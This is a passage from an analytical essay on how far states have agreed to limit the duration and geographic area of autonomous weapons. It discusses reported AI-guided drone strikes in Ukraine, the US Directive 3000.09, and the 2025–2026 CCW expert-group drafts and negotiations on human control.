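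The time this takes limits what supervision can achieve. Suppose a scout sees a bus turn into the valley. She needs two minutes to contact headquarters, headquarters needs five to decide, and the unit with the data link needs one to send the order. Nothing that happens in the last eight minutes before a strike can affect it, even though someone is watching throughout. The officer at the screen may be watching live video, but if she needs permission to abort, the force is acting on information that is several minutes old.

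Ekelhof is therefore right that we shouldn't look for a single controller, but the human judgement still has to be current. Twenty careful people can work on a strike and still send a munition into a street that none of them has looked at since morning. Dividing the work also makes it easier for each of them to assume that somebody else is checking.

Some of those contributors may now be computers. Article 36 pointed out that the parts of a weapon system can be in different places, so a drone under direct human control in effect becomes a different system once it takes instructions from a separate computer. The organisation wanted governments to review the whole combination again when this happens, and after software changes.

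Jensen would go further and let the machine keep the assessment up to date. He argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to carry it out, and that autonomous systems may one day do it at least as well as people. A munition that holds fire when it detects pedestrians already does a small part of this. But it could not detect with its camera that the air raid is over. A person or another system would have to send it that information, so even on Jensen's view the munition would often need a communications link.

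### What is known from Ukraine

Jamming has made the data link the weak point of drone warfare in Ukraine. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, Russia and Ukraine had until recently used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack. An operator chooses a target, and the drone locks on to it and steers itself the rest of the way. This resembles a homing missile with a very short flight, because the person has just looked at the target and the software does not have to find another. In Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers maintain that people still decide whether to attack, even with drones that find and follow targets by themselves.

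At least one reported test went much further. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* relays an account that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, gave to *New Scientist*. He said that in 2024 drones went to the front in a "Terminator Mode", without a video feed or any other connection, to kill whatever they found in a particular area. His company has not repeated the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar.

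Tom's Hardware reports that there were ten quadcopters. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the dead included "a couple of soldiers" and that a truck had been hit. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) gives a distance of three to five kilometres and a time of about ten minutes. It also reports that the drones made no recording and that the Ukrainian ministry did not answer questions.

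The account comes from the man who supplied the technology, and Small Wars Journal treats it as unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the test was short and covered a limited area, but nobody could have reconsidered the decision while it was under way. The operators relied on everyone in the area being an enemy fighter. If a soldier surrendered in those ten minutes, the drones had no way to report it. The later flights could not show what the dead had been doing when the quadcopters found them.

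Russia is experimenting with the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to five kilograms of explosive for 30 to 60 kilometres, according to Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had hit a Ukrainian site, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He had previously seen this setup only on another Russian drone, the V2U. He also thought Russia and Ukraine were both in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat.

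Beskrestnov has since claimed that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of such Molniyas every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector (UA.News, *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). His figure covers drones that can navigate by landmarks and work without constant contact with an operator, but it does not show how many of them chose their own targets.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

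On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that software had chosen the drone's aim point. Other outlets, including Semafor, picked up the story within hours. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) highlighted the drone's Nvidia minicomputer. These articles relay the newspaper's findings without confirming them independently.

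According to the Ukrainian account, operators programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station. As it approached, its software was meant to look for something it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks, and steer into it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded nearby.

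The evidence for autonomy comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators who examined wreckage. Meduza lists what they found:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of the group sent radio signals.
- The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars.
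- The unencrypted module held images of the terrain, for navigation, and code that indicated which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

The code is the strongest of these findings because only it bears directly on what the drone would attack, though the public has to rely on Ukrainian experts for what it contains. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna would not prove that a drone chose its target, because it could have followed a programmed route. Terrain images would not prove it either, because the drone could have used them only to navigate.

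Reporters saw two other drones with Nvidia modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product. But the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza connects the two intact drones with the attack, while Rzeczpospolita says they had failed to explode in earlier attacks.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considers this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider reports her view without a condition, but Rzeczpospolita's version, in which it holds only if the findings are confirmed, is the safer reading.

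Even if every finding is right, people made much of the decision. In the Ukrainian account, operators chose the petrol station and the software chose a point within it. Elke Schwarz and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey go a little beyond that in Asia Times, where they describe the drone as using AI to decide where and when to strike. Petrol stations were also a regular Russian target. Russia had destroyed more than 150 of them in three months with another drone, the Geran-2, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026).

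Limits on time and area might not have ruled out this attack. Zaporizhzhia is less than 20 kilometres from the front, a distance that a drone flying at, say, 100 kilometres an hour would cover in about 12 minutes, and the operators had confined the choice of target to one site. They could not have known who would be at the pumps when the drone arrived, but they could easily have foreseen that somebody would be, so the deaths did not depend on their assessment becoming outdated. If the station had no military use, the attack was already unlawful when the drone took off.

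A data link would have given someone a last chance to notice the people, or the building in the drone's path, and turn the drone away, but it would have saved the people only if that person had been willing to act.

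## Which limits of time and area have states accepted?

The United States wrote a time limit into its policy before states began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues. When the Department reissued the directive in January 2023, it added a limit on geographic area.

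If the commander in the valley wants her munition to search that valley for forty minutes, the 2023 version requires it to have a timer, a boundary and a reliable way of responding to both. If it has found no armoured vehicle after forty minutes, it must stop searching or prompt an operator to decide whether it should continue.

This rule gives no figures for time or area, because the commander sets the limits. If the commander intends a week-long search of a whole province, a weapon that stays within that week and that province complies with this part of the directive. The rule also does not cover changes on the road while the weapon is operating. If families appear in the twentieth minute, a munition with a forty-minute limit still complies.

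### Why a critic of "human control" wants limits

The United States has long resisted "human control" as the international standard, preferring the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have argued in Geneva that weapons should carry out their commanders' intentions, and that more manual control does not always help. For example, an operator has less manual control over a homing missile than over an unguided rocket, but the missile is more likely to hit its intended target.

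On this view, states can accept limits on time and area without conceding anything to the other side. A munition that keeps searching after the commander thinks the attack has ended may strike her own troops as they enter the valley, or vehicles they have just captured. Any armed force has reasons to prevent that, whatever it thinks about the moral weight of a human decision.

The American reasoning is closer to Article 36's than the dispute over the word "control" suggests. Both start from the commander's intent, but Moyes also required the commander to know the place where the weapon would be used. The directive's time and area rule requires the weapon to stay within the commander's plan, whether or not she knew enough to make it. The directive is also an internal policy, which the Department can rewrite without consulting anyone abroad.

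### From advice to a draft rule

In May 2023 the GGE adopted a report by consensus, so neither the United States nor Russia blocked it. The group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Because the limits applied only "when necessary", each state could decide whether a limit was needed.

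Later that year, states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a draft that he kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, deals with time and area in several places. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, the term that states use under the CCW.)

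Its strongest provision is a prohibition. Nobody may use such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. Duration and area come in a separate list of measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

- People assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting" the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.
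- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The phrase "including by limiting" makes limits a way to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. This follows the reasoning of nearly every account of human control that deals with time and area, but a government could still argue that it can foresee the effects well enough by other means. The limit on the number of engagements goes further than the American directive's rule on time and area, and addresses Article 36's concern that a single decision may come to cover dozens of strikes.

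The perimeter is a looser limit than it sounds, because it could enclose a whole province. The measure on deactivation is also loose, because a scattered mine that nobody can recall would satisfy it by destroying itself after 48 hours.

All of this was provisional. The GGE worked on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

### What happened to the limits in 2026

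According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial automatic transcripts, the Chair sent out a revised rolling text on 5 June, a draft final report on 7 July and further suggestions on 11 August. The group's last session opened on 31 August with thirty hours of meeting time left.

The limits were still in the July draft. In Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty named restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements among the points that states should keep. Her list omits one of the five items in the December text, the defined perimeter together with the restriction to military objects.

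Two days later the Chair presented a new draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he had split one of the measures on human control in two because some delegations thought its opening words were the most important part, but he kept the rest because it was "an essential measure for many". This description best fits the measure that begins with anticipating effects and goes on to limits of time and area. He also described part of the list as essentially in line with the 2023 report, in which the group first agreed on those limits.

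The group officially adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but the Chair had stopped the clock that afternoon and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. A story from the news agency AFP, published in The Express Tribune as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), noted the next day that the text was not yet public. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, has since listed it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The final report's exact wording on time and area was not available for comparison, so its entries in the last column of this table rest on participants' accounts.

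| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | 3 September | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | Yes | Yes, but disputed | Unclear |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes | Probably yes, wording unknown |
| Defined perimeter; military objects only | Yes | Apparently dropped | No sign of it | No sign of it |
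| No major change to the mission without human intervention | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes | Apparently yes |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, except explainability | Removed |
| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Yes | Yes | Removed | No sign of it |

The evidence that the limits survived is indirect. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the adopted text had lost, including references to ethical considerations and to the weapons' design and development. The list does not mention limits of time and area, although six days earlier the organisation had asked states to keep them. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the Chair presented the report to a preparatory committee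 the following week and said that it specified how people exercise control and judgement and included "relevant measures".

The lettering of the paragraphs also suggests that the limits either stayed in the list or were replaced. On 3 September, item (d) in the list of measures seems to have been about changes to the mission. On the evening of the 4th, shortly before adoption, Türkiye referred to item (d) as the one about mission parameters. If the limits had been removed overnight without a replacement, that item would have moved up to (c).

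However, the list had moved from paragraph 37 to paragraph 36, so a paragraph before it had been removed or merged with another. It may have been the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, since the United States had complained that this paragraph overlapped with its neighbours. The public statements do not show which paragraph it was.

### Losing the word "predictability"

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The December text contained none of these terms, the July draft contained all four, and the Chair had removed explainability by 3 September.

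How much this matters depends on the current form of the ban on unforeseeable effects. In the July draft, the requirement of predictability mainly concerned how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, while the ban concerned the outcome of using it in a particular place. If the ban is intact, states have kept the more important idea, that the outcome must be foreseeable, without using the word "predictability".

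But the two provisions supported each other. Shaya's radar experiments showed that software can recognise the ground around a vehicle instead of the vehicle, and a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of such software. A requirement of predictable functions would oblige developers to look for this problem before the munition reached the commander. According to the Chair, the adopted report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which preserves some of that duty.

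### Who chose the group of targets

Limits on a class of weapons achieve little if governments can define the class to exclude their own weapons. Paragraph 25 of the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, and a dispute arose over the phrase "specific group of targets". Before the report was adopted, the Chair stated for the record how he understood the phrase. The United Nations has published the transcript.

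On his reading, a specific group of targets is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that determines which objects to strike within a category counts as autonomous, even though people defined the category.

The four vehicles on the commander's screen are a specific group in this sense, while "armoured vehicles in the valley" is a category. She may intend to strike only those four, but her munition can recognise only the category. If the four leave and four other armoured vehicles arrive, the munition will select and strike those instead.

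The Chair therefore explained who must choose the group, but not how long the choice lasts. A government could call the munition non-autonomous because an officer had identified a formation at noon, and so exempt it from the limits on duration that would have kept her choice accurate. The better reading is that a weapon falls outside the characterisation only while it can strike nothing except what people chose, but the Chair did not state this explicitly.

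He was clearer that the characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A loitering munition with both a supervised and an unsupervised mode would therefore count, even if its manufacturer called the unsupervised mode a secondary function.

### New duties or a description of old ones

In accepting the text at the same meeting, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It takes the word "must" in the text to describe obligations that each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has fewer of these obligations than most states. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

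The point about constant control is fairly modest. Limits on time and area are useful partly because they can protect people when nobody is steering the weapon, and even Brehm, who argues for "active and constant" control, accepts frequent, periodic checks. The claim that the text creates no new standard matters more. IHL contains no general limit on duration, so if the measures only describe existing duties, a state that believes it can comply with IHL during a week-long search has no further reason to shorten it.

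Russia holds a similar position. It told the preparatory committee that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods themselves. It sees no convincing case for additional prohibitions and thinks these weapons can reduce the harm of war. Still, on 3 September it welcomed the new draft as a step towards consensus. That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, it proposed adding a passage agreed in 2019 about considering the risk of civilian casualties, unintended engagements and loss of control.

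The United States thought the same draft was a robust enough basis for further work and said its remaining concerns were technical questions about stating the law accurately. States belong to different treaties, so a "must" that restates an existing duty for one state may create a new duty for another. This concern is fair, but it led the United States to seek the removal of "must" from the paragraph on weapon reviews. The United States also rejected a clause on reviewing modified weapons, which Russia wanted to delete too. New software can change what a munition strikes even when the limits on time and area stay the same, so limits that were safe before an update may not be safe after it.

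Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs were missing. The paragraph that most delegations said they missed concerned the manufacture, acquisition and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The Chair had removed it because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" would have weakened existing duties.

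### The words "as feasible"

The phrase "as feasible" could also have weakened the limits. It appeared in the draft of 3 September, in the paragraph just before the list of measures. Sri Lanka objected that it turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference", and warned that a force could call supervision unfeasible whenever the fighting became intense. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the measures as an "optional menu". The campaign wanted them to be a baseline, and eventually obligations.

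Limiting a duty to what is feasible does not make it worthless, since IHL's duty to take precautions already has that limit. But if a force buys only munitions with no timer and no radio link, it will never be feasible for its commanders to limit a search or call it off. A rule with this limit is safer if it also requires forces to buy weapons their users can limit.

India was content with the paragraphs on human judgement but thought that the measures needed more discussion, so that armed forces could put them into practice. The request is reasonable, because an officer with a duty to limit "duration" would not know whether to count from launch, from arrival in the area or from the start of the search. If a munition flies for an hour before it starts searching, counting from launch would use up an hour more of the limit than counting from the start of the search.

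### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC has recommended limits on duration, geographical scope and scale since 2021, along with restrictions on targets and a requirement for human supervision. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It wanted states to keep the ban on weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate, the detailed measures on human control, and the requirements of predictability and reliability.

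It also proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the Ottawa Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The second addition gives some of the same protection as a time limit. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while but that is carrying only civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A rule that excludes the bus as a target from the start protects it however long the weapon searches.

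The restriction on types of target cannot replace limits of time and area, because civilians can be near a tank even when it is a lawful target. But it is much easier to check than whether a duration was short enough, because an inspector could examine a target profile to see whether it describes tanks or buses. The ICRC believed that the December text had contained this restriction, but the text said "military objects", which might include a bus while soldiers are using it.

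Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch was willing to leave the ban for later negotiations if states adopted the July text without weakening it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the September session, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a small majority.

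### A majority in New York and consensus in Geneva

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and can pass resolutions by majority, approved one calling for the negotiation of an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes an ICRC statement that 163 states supported the call. That is more than double the 76 that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the Geneva text, but supporting a general call for negotiations commits a government to less than accepting a particular draft as the basis for them. Such resolutions are also not binding.

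The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Before the CCW's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, but they did not succeed. Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

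The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, WFTV).

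The new mandate to "elaborate" an instrument calls for more than further discussion. But states have not accepted any binding international limit on how long autonomous weapons in general may search or over how large an area. At most, they have agreed that such limits are one way to keep the weapons' effects foreseeable and under control. The American directive is stricter about whether a weapon stays within its limits, but it lets the commander set them.

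### Why nobody has written down a number

The directive, the 2023 report and the December rolling text contain no figures in hours or square kilometres. Some weapons treaties do set numerical limits. Besides the one-hour rule of 1907 for drifting sea mines, the CCW's 1996 protocol requires that at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in a thousand still work after 120 days. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some sensor-fuzed weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, each munition holds fewer than ten submunitions and each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.

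These figures limit how long a weapon that nobody controls can go on doing harm, and manufacturers can build them into the fuze. Nobody expects a commander's assessment of a road to still be accurate thirty days after her unit scattered mines on it. A limit on autonomous weapons that marked the point where human control stops being meaningful would have to depend on what the commander knows, which varies from one place to the next.

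In the invented example of people walking into a circle, a search could last an hour in the desert but only 36 seconds in the town at the same level of risk. A worldwide limit of an hour would therefore be far too long for the town, while a limit of 36 seconds would forbid desert searches that endanger almost nobody.

The weapon's speed matters as well. If a munition scans a strip of ground of width *w* while flying at speed *v* for a time *T*, it can search an area of up to

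*A* = *wvT*

A munition that searches a strip 200 metres wide covers up to 20 square kilometres in an hour if it flies at 100 kilometres an hour, and up to 60 if it flies at 300. Under the same time limit, the faster munition would come across three times as many vehicles if they were spread evenly, so a limit on duration would need to be combined with one on area or on the number of engagements.

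Enemies can also adapt to a published figure. If every munition had to stop searching after thirty minutes, a radar crew could keep its radar off for thirty-one minutes. Governments would be reluctant to accept that, or to reveal how their weapons perform while negotiating the number. In a forum that needs consensus, each state would defend a figure that its existing weapons could meet. A state whose loitering munitions fly for nine hours would probably not agree to a one-hour limit. These are likely reasons for the absence of numbers, though they do not appear in the GGE's texts.

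### A fixed ceiling or a limit for each attack

A limit set for each attack avoids these problems, since the commander can allow for the traffic, the target and what her scouts can see. It also makes her consider the conditions of that attack, whereas a fixed legal limit of an hour might tempt her to set the timer to the full hour.

If limits on duration and area are left entirely to an armed force's discretion, the same force chooses the limit and judges whether it was strict enough. Proportionality has the same weakness, but it compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, and nobody can measure either exactly. Duration and area are easy to measure, so leaving them to discretion gives up a rare chance to write a rule that outsiders could check.

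States could set a ceiling for one kind of use, even though critics of fixed numbers are right that no single figure could define sufficient control everywhere. For example, they could agree that no weapon may search on its own for longer than thirty minutes in or near a town, and still require commanders to choose a shorter time whenever they cannot foresee what will happen over the full thirty minutes. The ceiling would rule out the most extreme claims, such as that a single approval can cover a week-long search of a city, and the commander's duty to judge each attack would govern searches within the ceiling.

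A default time limit would be more flexible. A commander could exceed it if a senior officer recorded why the assessment would remain accurate for longer, perhaps because the navy had closed that stretch of sea. This resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default, but it lets the force itself make exceptions instead of requiring states to agree on them. The choice of thirty minutes over forty would be somewhat arbitrary, like the thirty days for scattered mines, but a force that wanted more time would have to give its reasons before the attack.

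Every attack with an autonomous weapon has limits of time and area, whether or not a treaty specifies them. Someone sets a timer and draws a boundary, or fuel limits how long and how far the weapon can travel. Even if states cannot agree on figures, they could require that users be able to set both limits and that the weapon record the settings. Investigators could then see how long the commander had allowed the weapon to operate, and ask what she knew about the target area for the final minutes of that period.
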